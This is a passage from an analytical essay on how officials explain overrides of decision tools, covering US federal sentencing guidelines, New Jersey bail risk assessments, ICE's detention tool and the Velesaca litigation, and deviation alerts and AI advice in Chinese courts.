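Judges overrode the guidelines more often when appeal courts deferred to them than when appeal courts reviewed their sentences closely. But prosecutors' choices also affect these figures, because many people receive sentences below the range as a reward for helping an investigation. Sentences below the range for other reasons rose from 10% of cases in 1996 to 18% in 2001, but prosecutors had requested or accepted many of these too, especially in quick plea deals for immigration cases near the Mexican border. The Commission began counting such deals separately in 2003. Judges went below the range without the government's backing in about 5% of cases in 2004, 12% in 2006 and 18% in 2010.

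The advisory guidelines also changed the kind of reason judges gave. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) describes two decades in which judges relied less on departures and more on variances. Since November 2025 the manual has contained only a few departures, such as the reduction for helping prosecutors. Judges now calculate the range and then weigh the factors in the statute. The National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) describes this process as two steps instead of three.

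Judges still have to explain a sentence outside the range, because the statute, not the manual, imposes that duty. But one statutory factor is the "history and characteristics of the defendant", which could cover almost anything. When departures needed a ground that the guidelines permitted, a reviewer could more easily reject a judge's reason as not allowed.

### Reporting judges to Congress

The PROTECT Act also changed who could read the record. Courts had to send the Commission a report on every sentence, including the written reasons, and the Commission had to give these reports to the House and Senate judiciary committees on request. The Attorney General could get data files that named the judge. The act also pressed the Justice Department to report lenient departures to Congress or tighten its own policies on opposing them. In July 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told federal prosecutors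 to notify headquarters about many of the departures they had opposed.

Supporters saw this as ordinary accountability. Congress had set up the guidelines so that similar crimes would get similar sentences, and departures were rising. Federal judges are unelected and serve for life, and prosecutors rarely appealed lenient sentences. If neither voters nor appeal courts were checking these judges, legislators could reasonably want to know who was departing from the guidelines and why.

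Opponents saw a threat to judges' independence. The House Judiciary Committee had already sought sentencing records from James Rosenbaum, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, after he testified in favor of shorter sentences for minor participants in drug crimes. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting information about particular judges could look like an effort to "intimidate individual judges". Congress did not need the judges' names to study whether the guidelines were working.

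The rise to 72% in the share of sentences inside the range fits either view. Judges may have stopped giving unjustified leniency, or they may have imposed sentences they thought too long because they wanted to avoid a committee's attention. We can't tell which happened without knowing whether the departures that disappeared were justified. The act changed the appeal standard and the permitted grounds for departure at the same time, so nobody can say how much the reporting contributed.

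The opponents had the better argument about the Justice Department's reports, which covered only lenient sentences, so a judge who gave someone too long a sentence had nothing to fear from them. Albright describes the same lopsided incentive for bail judges. At least Congress could not easily remove the judges it was watching or cut their pay, whereas in China reports on departures go to a judge's own superiors.

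### Who can read the reasons today

The written reasons go to the probation service, the Commission and, if the sentence includes prison, the Bureau of Prisons. The lawyers in the case normally see them too. The committees and the Attorney General still have the access they gained in 2003.

The public usually can't read the form. The 2015 version attached to Gleeson's opinion is marked "Not for Public Disclosure". In a case before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, a judge had imposed twelve months where the range was two to eight months, and the written explanation is under seal. Some secrecy is justified, because a public form could reveal which prisoners had informed on others. Anyone can still listen to the reasons in court or order a transcript, but collecting transcripts from thousands of hearings is slow and expensive.

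The Commission also publishes data on individual sentences without the judges' names, which makes it hard for a journalist or defense lawyer to notice that one judge keeps giving the same excuse for the same lawyer's clients. The Justice Department could look for that pattern much more easily, but it also prosecutes all of these cases.

### Judges followed recommendations that were wrong

Requiring officials to explain overrides makes the recommendation the default, so it matters what happens when someone miscalculates it. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied this using mistakes in worksheets for Maryland's advisory state guidelines. About a tenth of the worksheets contained errors, so some people got a recommendation that was too high or too low for reasons unrelated to their crime.

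The researchers needed these mistakes because judges would often choose the sentence the guidelines recommend anyway. If a judge already thinks armed robbery deserves a long sentence, giving the long sentence that the guidelines recommend doesn't show that they influenced the judge. But a judge who gives a longer sentence when an arithmetic mistake has raised the recommended one is probably responding to the number.

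In drug cases, mistaken recommendations moved sentences about half as much as the usual relationship between the two would predict. For violent crimes, Bushway and colleagues found a similar effect when the recommendation was too high and a larger one when it was too low. They found no effect for property crimes, perhaps because judges see so many of these that they have their own idea of the right sentence.

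An advice record would show most of these errors as agreement, as it would if somebody had altered the worksheet on purpose. Federal defendants have some protection because both sides see the probation officer's report and can dispute the facts in it. But if the error suits both sides, perhaps because they have agreed on a plea deal, neither has much reason to point it out.

### New Jersey's rule for bail judges

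When New Jersey largely replaced cash bail in January 2017, it also adopted a rule about explaining overrides. Its judges use the Public Safety Assessment, the tool tested in the Dane County trial. The tool scores people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of committing new crimes. The state then combines the scores with the current charges to produce a recommendation.

The charges can matter more than the scores. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022) sets out the twelve steps of the calculation. Suppose a man's scores lead to a recommendation of release with the second of three levels of monitoring. If he faces one of certain serious charges, the recommendation rises to the third level. If he also faces one of certain weapons charges, it rises to home detention with an electronic tag. For some charges the recommendation is "no release" whatever the scores are,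 and in 2022 the legislature added a list of gun crimes to those charges. Police and prosecutors can therefore change the recommendation by changing the charge, even though they can't change the person's criminal record.

A judge who goes against the recommendation "shall provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". Another part of the law requires written reasons for every detention order. A judge can therefore avoid writing an explanation only by releasing the defendant on the recommended conditions, so for most defendants the option that takes the least writing is also the one the law favors. For people charged with the listed gun crimes, a judge has to write an explanation either way.

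The rule soon produced appeals. Sabatino (2017), in *State of New Jersey v. C.W*, reviewed the release of a 20-year-old accused of trying to sexually assault a child. The defendant scored 1 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of new crimes, but the recommendation was not to release him. The scores left out his juvenile record, which included a similar offense and a sentence of three years in a juvenile facility. The trial judge released him to home detention without explaining why he rejected the advice.

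The appeal court told the judge to supply the missing explanation. Two days later he sent a statement that summarized the lawyers' arguments and mentioned the low scores again, but never referred to the recommendation. The appeal court returned the case for reconsideration. It suspected that the judge had innocently misread the recommendation. A second part listed conditions to use "if released", so he may have thought that it treated release and detention as equally good. The court system had already dropped that format. The defense argued that the advice was automatic for this kind of charge, but Sabatino held that a judge has to explain departing even from automatic advice.

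Later that year, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent another case, *State v. Baker* (2017), back to the trial judge solely for a written explanation of why he had not followed a recommendation to detain. Like federal appeal courts reviewing sentences after *Gall*, New Jersey's appeal courts defer to a bail judge's conclusion unless the judge gives inadequate reasons or gets the law wrong.

An explanation is more useful when it is specific enough for a reviewer to check. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, Rabner (2018) reviewed a judge's refusal, against two recommendations, to detain a man charged over a shooting and 349 bags of heroin. The state's highest court agreed with the judge's correction to one assessment, which had wrongly counted the shooting charges as already "pending" when the drug offense happened. But it sent the case back because of other problems in his reasoning. He should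 not have treated two earlier drug convictions as one, had apparently given too little weight to nine missed court dates and had been wrong to discount evidence because an informant might be unreliable. If the judge had written only "recommendation not appropriate", the court could not have separated his valid correction from his mistakes.

### A second reason protects the first

In the same ruling, Rabner considered the case of Hassan Travis, whose scores were both 1, the lowest possible. The tool had recommended against release only because the charge was robbery. The court decided that such a recommendation could not justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes with a possible life sentence. The legislature partly reversed this in 2022 by allowing a "no release" recommendation to count as sufficient evidence for certain gun charges, although the prosecution must still prove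 that detention is necessary.

People already in jail could ask for a new hearing if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation of this kind, but New Jersey Courts told them that orders that "clearly set forth multiple reasons" were not eligible. This makes sense if the other reasons were real. But it also means that orders could be reopened if the judge had honestly written that the recommendation decided the matter, and not if the judge had routinely added "seriousness of the offense" to every order.

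Officials can learn from appeals which reasons not to give. In 2021 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that judges may not detain people to prevent immigration officers from removing them. Prosecutors had argued openly for such detention because they thought it was lawful. The ruling should stop judges who want to obey the law, probably the large majority. But a judge who still wants to detain someone for that purpose now knows to cite weak ties to the area instead, which the law allows.

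### New Jersey doesn't report how often judges override

There is little data on how New Jersey judges use this freedom. The New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024 has sections on new crimes, missed court dates, the jail population and the accuracy of the tool, but none on how often judges depart from its recommendations. It does show that the scores help predict new charges. Among people released in 2023, 10.9% of those with the lowest score for new crimes faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest.

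Rengifo (2021), in *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots*, reports on a random sample of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. In 16% of them, prosecutors asked for a level of monitoring other than the one recommended, and judges mostly agreed and made the monitoring stricter. In 39%, the judge's review showed at least one sign of being cut short, such as not telling the defendant the risk score. Older defendants and most Latino defendants got less thorough reviews.

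These hearings were about supervised release, so the 16% isn't an override rate for detention. But the 39% suggests a problem that a rule about overrides would miss, because a judge who followed the advice after barely looking at the case wouldn't have to explain the decision.

### Whether reasons reveal a motive

The problems found in these appeals were missing explanations, legal mistakes and misread records. They are worth catching, but most are not improper in the sense used here. No bribe or grudge came to light in any of the appeals, and a corrupt judge can still choose a reason that passes review.

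The federal form made this easier by printing the acceptable reasons. The 2015 version has tick boxes for age, employment record, family ties, military service and several dozen other grounds. The instruction to explain the choice adds some protection, but Donohue (2019) points out in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* that federal judges need only note that they considered the relevant factors. He concludes that a judge is nearly as much of a black box as a sentencing algorithm.

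Standard reasons could still help an investigator who reads many of them together, for example to see whether a judge cites family ties only for one lawyer's clients. The investigator would need the judge's name, the lawyer's name and the forms for similar people who didn't get the same favor, including those sentenced within the range. Federal judges don't have to write a reason for most sentences within the range.

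Requiring judges to explain overrides also deters honest overrides more than corrupt ones. In an invented example, a judge decides 1,000 cases. The judge thinks the recommendation is slightly wrong in 100 of them and badly wrong in 20, and has been bribed to ignore it in 2. With no duty to give reasons, the judge overrides all 122. Once the law requires a written explanation, the judge stops overriding in the 100 cases of slight disagreement but still overrides in the other 22, including the 2 bribed ones.

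| | No explanation needed | Explanation needed for overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Slight disagreements | 100 | 0 |
| Serious disagreements | 20 | 20 |
| Bribes | 2 | 2 |
| Total overrides | 122 | 22 |
| Share that are improper | 1.6% | 9.1% |

The duty has not prevented either bribe, because a bribe is worth more to the judge than an hour of writing. It has made the auditor's job much easier, since the auditor now has 22 files to read instead of 122. But 100 people now get a decision that the judge thought slightly wrong. This may do no harm if the judge's small corrections were mostly mistakes, as many overrides seem to have been in the mid-Atlantic city. If the recommendation was too harsh or somebody had miscalculated it, those people spend extra time in jail.

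A bribed judge in federal court often doesn't have to override the advice, contrary to what the example assumes. If the guideline range is 97 to 121 months, the judge can take two years off a sentence by choosing the bottom instead of the top, and only has to tick a box on the form. A defendant might pay a great deal for those two years, and the advice record would show that the judge had followed the guidelines.

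Gleeson's remedy was to change the form so that judges give reasons for every sentence, as the statute already requires. Judges would probably write a lot of boilerplate to handle the extra work. It would take less work to require full explanations in a random sample of the cases where judges followed the advice, with the sample chosen after the decisions. Judges could then no longer avoid scrutiny by staying inside the range, and an auditor would have some ordinary cases to compare with the overrides.

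## How US immigration officials rewrote the tool they kept overriding

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people, also makes officials explain in writing why they reject a tool's advice. Unlike a bail judge in New Jersey, ICE's headquarters can rewrite the formula behind the recommendation, and at least once it did so to reduce the number of overrides.

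When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it has to decide whether to detain them while an immigration court hears the case. Federal law requires detention for some people, such as those convicted of certain crimes. ICE can detain others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without a bond. The regulations require officers to decide these cases individually, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to disappear. So an officer acts improperly if they detain someone because the office detains everyone, or to make a political point, whatever the tool recommends.

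### Two ratings and a recommendation

ICE piloted its tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012 and began using it nationwide in January 2013. Like the bail tools, it is a points system. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe it as an attempt to curb detention by tying detention to danger and flight risk.

An earlier report by the same researchers, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), explains how the tool works. An officer interviews the person, and the software adds information from government databases, including the FBI's criminal records. It then rates the person low, medium or high for danger to the public, and separately for flight risk. In the early versions, family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer counted toward a lower flight risk.

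The danger rating could be harsh. Until 2015, two traffic offenses in the past five years were enough for someone to be rated a medium danger. Unauthorized immigrants could easily reach that level by driving to work, because many states did not give them licenses.

The two ratings together led to one of four recommendations: detain the person without bond, detain them unless they paid a bond, release them, or let a supervisor decide. The officer recorded whether they agreed and typed an explanation if they did not. A supervisor read the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision, normally within 48 hours of the arrest. The record held both the officer's response and the supervisor's decision.

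The people ICE detained saw none of this. According to The Intercept, ICE gave them a basic form stating only that it had decided to detain them.

### Officers objected most to low-risk ratings

The Obama administration expected some officers to resist the tool. Many officers thought the administration's immigration policy was too lenient, and in 2012 a group of ICE agents sued over it. The administration hoped the tool would nudge officers toward detaining fewer people, and it let them record their objections.

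Koulish and Calvo (2019), in the working paper *The Human Factor*, studied those objections in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. ICE used 19 versions of the tool in that time, and the researchers looked most closely at the two in use around presidential elections.

| Version of the tool | Officers disagreed, people rated low danger | Officers disagreed, people rated high danger |
|---|---|---|
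| 2.3 (2012–13) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 (2015–16) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

By 2016 officers almost never objected when the tool rated someone highly dangerous, but they still objected to one in five low ratings. This suggests that they wanted to detain more people than the tool recommended. Some of them may instead have been objecting to detention, because the tool could recommend detaining a person of low danger who seemed likely to flee. But a later study by the political scientist David Hausman found that officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them.

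Koulish and Calvo also tried to separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the officers' attitudes. They estimated how much of the gap between low and high ratings came from things they could measure, such as flight risk and the number and mix of cases in each office. They called the remainder "punitive bias", which was 4.7 percentage points for version 2.3 and 9.9 for version 6.3. That label is too strong, because the remainder also includes the effect of anything in a person's file that the researchers did not have.

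The timing of the disagreements is better evidence of an improper motive. As the 2016 election approached, the overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although ICE did not change the scoring. Officers also disagreed with the tool more often on Thursdays than on Fridays, which is hard to explain by differences in the people they had arrested.

On Monday, September 26, 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. In the 44 days around the announcement, officers disagreed with an average of 26% of low-danger ratings. That Tuesday they disagreed with 43.5%, and on Wednesday with 53.1%. The endorsement could not have made the people in custody more dangerous, so if the jump is real, politics probably influenced some of these overrides.

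The jump is less certain than it looks. There were only about 115 low-danger cases a day, so a few busy offices could have moved the figures a lot. The working paper's statistical model of the same 44 days also puts the average rate of disagreement with low ratings at 7.4%, not 26%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. In that model, the endorsement widened the gap between low and high ratings by 4.6 points, which is barely statistically significant. The abstract of the journal version, *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2021), still reports that political factors affected disagreement.

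Even if the effect is real, nobody could use it to identify a particular improper override. Officials objected to about a quarter of low ratings on an average day, so many of Wednesday's objections would have happened anyway. Officials explained each objection, but Koulish and Calvo counted the objections without analyzing the wording of the explanations.

### Headquarters treated overrides as errors in the tool

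ICE's headquarters had the same record long before the researchers did. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool's performance by how often officers overrode it.

The override rate is worth looking at, because if experienced officers keep rejecting a recommendation, the tool may be missing something they can see. But, as with the mid-Atlantic bail judges, the rate can't show whether the officers or the tool were wrong. To find out, ICE would have needed to check whether the people it released came to their hearings and whether they committed crimes.

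In January 2014, ICE headquarters wrote to its field offices to announce new scoring. Koulish and Calvo recount that the agency wanted the tool to fit both its priorities and the decisions officers were actually making, so that there would be a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people got a low danger rating.

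An invented example shows how such a change affects an advice record. Suppose ICE arrests 100 people who each have one old, minor conviction. The tool recommends releasing all of them, but officials detain 60, so the record contains 60 overrides, each with a written explanation. Then headquarters changes the scoring so that the tool recommends detaining all 100, and officials keep making the same decisions.

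| | Old scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People detained | 60 | 60 |
| People released | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides | 60 detentions | 40 releases |
| Who has to explain | Officials who detain | Officials who release |

The number of overrides has fallen by a third, although nobody's treatment has changed. If some of the 60 detentions were improper, a reviewer who reads only the overrides will no longer find them. Officials now have to justify releasing people instead of detaining them.

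Staff at headquarters can hide thousands of overrides by rewriting the tool, without entering anything false, whereas an official who falsifies an entry to make the tool agree can hide only one at a time and risks being caught. The staff may not intend to hide anything if they believe they are correcting a bad tool.

### Removing bond, then release

The next big change came more from policy than from overrides. In November 2014 President Obama announced that immigration enforcement would focus on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. In February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool to match. Most of the old questions about home and family no longer counted. Flight risk now depended mainly on whether someone had entered the country or received a deportation order since the start of 2014, or had abused a visa. Someone who had arrived that spring could no longer get a low flight-risk rating, even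 with a good lawyer and a stable home.

The same revision made the tool more lenient in one respect, because most traffic offenses no longer counted toward the danger rating. But it also stopped the tool from recommending bond. After that, the tool recommended release only for people it rated low on both scales.

In February 2017, soon after Trump took office, the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. ICE began arresting many more low-risk people, whom the tool still often recommended for release. In New York, the override rate for people rated a low danger rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. On June 5, ICE removed the tool's release recommendation, and the rate quickly fell.

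Koulish and Evans think the overrides helped cause this second removal. They may be right, but the secretary's instructions could have caused both the overrides and the new version. The evidence that overrides led to the 2014 change is stronger, because headquarters wrote at the time that it wanted fewer of them.

Koulish and Evans published yearly figures for New York City and the surrounding counties. They cover people whom ICE was legally free to release.

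| Year | Tool: detain without bond | Tool: bond | Tool: release | Tool: supervisor decides | Actually got release or bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50% | 26% | 1% | 23% | 40% |
| 2014 | 53% | 15% | 7% | 25% | 40% |
| 2015 | 75% | 1% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| 2016 | 72% | 0% | 5% | 22% | 6% |
| 2017 | 80% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| 2018 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 2% |

The largest fall by far came in 2015, under Obama, two years before ICE removed the release recommendation. The 2017 change mattered more for the safest people, those rated low on both scales. ICE detained 35% of them without bond in 2014, 61% in 2016 and 96% in 2018.

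Supervisors also detained most people when the tool left the decision to them. In 2018 it left 440 cases to a supervisor, but only 52 people in the whole table got release or bond that year. Even if all 52 were among the 440, supervisors detained 88% of that group.

### Releases fell by half

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated the effect of the June 2017 change by comparing decisions shortly before and after it. The share of people who got release or bond fell from about 10% to about 5%.

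ICE had also changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode it only slightly more often, even though it was recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

As in Kentucky, fear of blame may be part of the explanation, because an officer who released someone could no longer point to the tool if that person then committed a crime. But ICE officers, unlike Kentucky's judges, answer to supervisors, and they may have understood the missing release option as an order. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence explains why they almost never overrode advice to detain, while bail judges in other studies did so fairly often.

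ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, so Hausman could not separate the two effects. The method also assumes that nothing else, such as a new instruction to a field office, abruptly changed releases at that moment.

A government can choose to detain more immigrants, as long as it stays within the law. Hausman objects that ICE did this through a software change the public could not see. According to The Intercept, Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release option the year before.

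### Outsiders had to sue for the data

A group of outside lawyers and academics obtained the tool's scoring rules, training materials and internal memos through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. They filed five requests and sued in 2016. A January 2017 settlement required the government to certify that it had found and handed over all the relevant records in certain categories. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) then made the tool's method public for the first time.

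The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) separately requested data on decisions in New York and also had to sue to get it, according to its *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The data led NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organization, to file another lawsuit in February 2020. They alleged that ICE's New York office had an unannounced policy of detaining virtually everyone it arrested.

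The lawsuit had to challenge a policy because federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment about whether to release a particular person. A detainee therefore could not ask a federal judge to examine one suspicious override. Detainees could ask an immigration judge for bond, and according to the lawsuit about 40% got it, but they often waited weeks or months for a proper hearing.

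The judge, Alvin Hellerstein, ordered the New York office to stop in March 2020 and explained his reasons that May. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, he relied on an analysis Hausman had done for the plaintiffs. Of the people the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk, ICE had detained 53% without bond between January 2013 and early June 2017. From then until September 2019, it detained 96%.

ICE denied having a no-release policy, rather than arguing that such a policy would be legal, and offered its overrides as evidence. The data showed officials departing from the tool more often than before, and ICE said this showed they were using their own judgment. It also pointed out that the tool increasingly left the decision to supervisors. The record of overrides therefore helped ICE present a near-automatic practice as a series of individual decisions.

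Hellerstein was not persuaded, because neither point explained why releases had collapsed. ICE also said that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, but it did not show that this share had changed around 2017. A senior official in the New York office had sworn that officers considered each person individually, but Hellerstein answered that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

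The number of rejected recommendations was itself powerful evidence in Harris County, but it would have been nearly useless in New York by 2020. The Intercept reports that the New York office had departed from the tool less than 1% of the time since 2017, so an auditor who looked only at recent overrides would have seen almost perfect compliance. The plaintiffs could show that something was wrong because ICE had also stored the risk ratings and final decisions, going back to when it still released people.

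The lead plaintiff, Jose Velesaca, might well have stayed in detention even under a proper procedure. He had two drunk-driving convictions, and an immigration judge who heard his case individually also refused to release him.

Hellerstein's order barred the New York office from applying stricter practices than it had used before June 6, 2017, but releases had already collapsed by then. In 2016, only 6% of eligible people got release or bond. Hellerstein acknowledged that the change had come sometime between 2015 and 2017, but thought he did not need to say exactly when. If the office had gone back to its early 2017 practices, it would still have detained nearly everyone.

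### ICE's opponents get the record

ICE and the plaintiffs kept arguing about whether the office was obeying the order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* lists an appeal that the government withdrew, a motion to enforce the order and months of settlement talks. The two sides settled in March 2022, without ICE admitting that it had ever had a no-release policy.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) sets out an unusually good advice record. Every three months for three years, ICE had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers a spreadsheet with each person's risk ratings, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and the supervisor agreed, and the final decision. For every person covered by the settlement, officers also had to record the main considerations behind the decision on a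 worksheet, whether or not they followed the tool, much as Gleeson wanted for federal sentences. The lawyers got the worksheets every month.

But the settlement let ICE change the tool however it liked. If a change removed one of the items in the spreadsheet, ICE only had to tell the lawyers. The tool still could not recommend release or bond, though ICE agreed to remind officers of this and tell them that both options "are always available". A serious breach of the settlement could extend the three years, unless the breach was a failure to send the data.

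The new reasons and reminders made little difference. The lawyers went back to court in March 2025 and said, citing ICE's own figures, that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*, 2025).

On August 7, 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, writing that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way". Newsday reports that since March 2022 the office had released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%. Nearly all of that period was under President Biden, so the practice had outlasted the administration that removed the release recommendation.

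The record therefore let outsiders prove a breach, but it did not prevent one. Officers knew that hostile lawyers would read every worksheet, but they had little to fear. The settlement did not let the court overturn individual decisions, and a supervisor who wanted people detained would not object to the pattern.

Hellerstein ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order also extends monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply. Anne Venhuizen, one of the lawyers, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear". The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. It is unclear whether the tool can once again recommend release.

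## How Chinese courts report departures to a judge's superiors

In some Chinese courts, a judge who gets a deviation alert about an unusual draft judgment has to justify the draft to the court's leaders before going ahead. ICE officers also explain their overrides to supervisors, but judges are supposed to decide cases independently. Unlike the members of Congress who wanted reports on US judges, the court's leaders have great influence over a judge's career, and they may want an improper result themselves.

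### The leaders above a judge

A single judge decides most routine cases in China, and panels of three to seven judges decide others. Their superiors are a division chief, the court's vice-presidents and its president, who are Party members with political duties as well as legal ones. A committee of these leaders discusses the most sensitive cases, and a higher court can guide a lower one. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes an older system in which a judgment became valid only once a leader had signed it. Outsiders could see very little of this process, and corruption was widespread.

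In 2015 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, stopped leaders from signing off on judgments in cases they had not heard, and made judges responsible for their own decisions for life. But leaders still had to supervise four types of case: group disputes that might threaten social stability, difficult cases with a large effect on society, cases that might conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, and cases in which someone has reported the judge for misconduct. A leader who disagrees with the judge in one of these cases may not rewrite the judgment, and has to refer the case to the committee or to an advisory meeting of judges and court leaders.

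The third type is relevant here because when software finds a conflict with earlier decisions, a leader has an accepted reason to get involved. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2021 also lets leaders supervise other cases when they consider it necessary. They can, for example, read the file, attend the hearing or ask the judge to reconsider. Under the guidance, these steps do not count as interference if leaders stay within their authority.

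Leaders have become more involved since then. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, an article on how Chinese courts manage trials, Fan (2025) describes a push since 2023 for leaders to read and check judges' work, and warns that this may conflict with making judges responsible for their own decisions. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual work report, reports that leaders checked 14.163 million cases in 2025. That is equivalent to about 39% of the cases Chinese courts closed that year. A judge may therefore have to satisfy a superior whether or not software has flagged the decision.

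These leaders have their own reasons to dislike unusual judgments. Fan (2025) argues in a second article, *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, that supervision lets them put judicial policy into practice, share out the court's performance targets and link the quality of a judge's work to personnel decisions. Papagianneas adds that a lower court's ranking suffers when a higher court reverses its decisions or sends them back. Even an honest division chief might therefore prefer a judge to stick to the usual result.

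### From a search to a justification

A deviation alert depends on a search for similar cases. *Smart courts, smart justice* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes Faxin 2.0, a search system that the Supreme People's Court developed for courts across the country. The system reads the digital case file, picks out the facts, the legal relationships and the points in dispute, and finds earlier cases that match. It sorts these cases by authority, starting with the "guiding cases", which rank highest officially, and suggests the relevant parts of the law.

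The legal scholar Jiajun Luo has used fieldwork and court documents to study what judges do with such searches. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that before they rule, judges must look at the similar cases that the software selects. When a draft differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the judge gets an alert, and some platforms also propose a "correction". A judge who wants to keep the original draft has to justify it to the court's leaders before proceeding.

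Luo found that authorities inside the courts, not the law, often decide what counts as a similar case. So the people who receive a judge's justification may also have helped set the standard the judge departed from, as ICE's headquarters did when it rewrote its tool.

In an invented example, a judge drafts a six-month sentence for a thief, and the software finds similar cases that ended in 12 to 15 months. The judge may have chosen the shorter sentence because the man stole to pay for his daughter's medicine and has already repaid the victim. Or the man's family may have bribed the judge, who writes down the same explanation. Or the court's president, a friend of the family, may have asked for the short sentence. The software issues the same alert in all three cases, but in the third, the judge explains the sentence to the president who asked for it.

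New Jersey's rule about explaining bail decisions is more useful than the Chinese procedure for catching improper overrides, because both sides can read the explanation and an appeal court can reject it. A Chinese judge explains a draft to a superior before there is any judgment to appeal, and the parties may never learn of the discussion. If the judge gives in and changes the draft, the final judgment will look like ordinary agreement with the similar cases.

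Luo thinks the process creates a presumption against independent reasoning. That seems likely, because a judge who follows the similar cases doesn't have to talk to a superior. But Luo gives no figures for how often the software issues alerts or how often leaders reject a judge's justification. If leaders approve nearly every departure, the process may do little more than irritate judges.

Some courts are also testing software that drafts the whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that the software offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views. Overrides could become rare in such a court simply because they take much more effort than accepting the draft.

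### The claim that every rejection needs a written explanation

Chen's July 2022 newspaper report, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, made the system sound much more comprehensive. It cited the Supreme People's Court as saying that AI had a role in every verdict. In a widely repeated version of the report, Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its recommendation. If that were true, China would have a record of AI advice in tens of millions of cases a year.

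Courts across China probably don't all require judges to justify rejecting AI advice. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion, a guideline for all courts, on their use of AI. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) reports that the opinion required courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, which suggests that AI wasn't already advising on every case. The opinion also requires that judges always make the rulings and treats AI results as supplemental references, which fits poorly with a national duty to justify rejecting them.

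The court's president, Zhang Jun, took a similar position in a speech to China's legislature in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that courts must develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, that AI must keep an "assistive" role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

But a judge who is free to reject the software's advice may still have to explain the decision to a superior. The 2022 opinion allows courts to use AI results as references when supervising judges, and the Supreme People's Court expected AI to spot irregularities in how judges handle cases. Luo's account of deviation alerts is therefore consistent with the official position.

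Local practice varies widely. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025) dates the use of AI in Chinese criminal justice to 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software. Since then the central authorities have mostly set general aims and left local courts to experiment, often with private technology companies. Papagianneas therefore finds large differences between cities and regions, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* concludes that there is no typical "smart court". The authorities promoted Jiangxi province's supervision platform as a model, but the province's high court admitted that some local courts made little use of it.

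According to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, courts had built separate information systems that did not share data. The court is now moving them onto a single national platform, after pilots in several provinces. Without such a platform, recording every rejected recommendation in 2022 would have been very hard.

The popular version of the 2022 report seems to describe a practice in some courts as a national rule. "A role in every verdict" might have meant only transcribing the hearing or searching for precedents. But the claim could become more accurate, because the court wants its national platform to issue warnings while a case is in progress instead of leaving supervisors to find problems afterwards.

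### Why judges agreed with Shanghai's AI more often

Shanghai's "206" system gives advice throughout a criminal case, from whether to detain a suspect to how long a sentence should be. The city's high court developed it with the technology company iFlytek, and the team included staff from the courts, the prosecutors' offices and the police. It uses a deep-learning AI model trained on past verdicts, rather than a points system like those in American bail courts. It considers more than 50 facts, including the suspect's job history and whether the victim has forgiven them.

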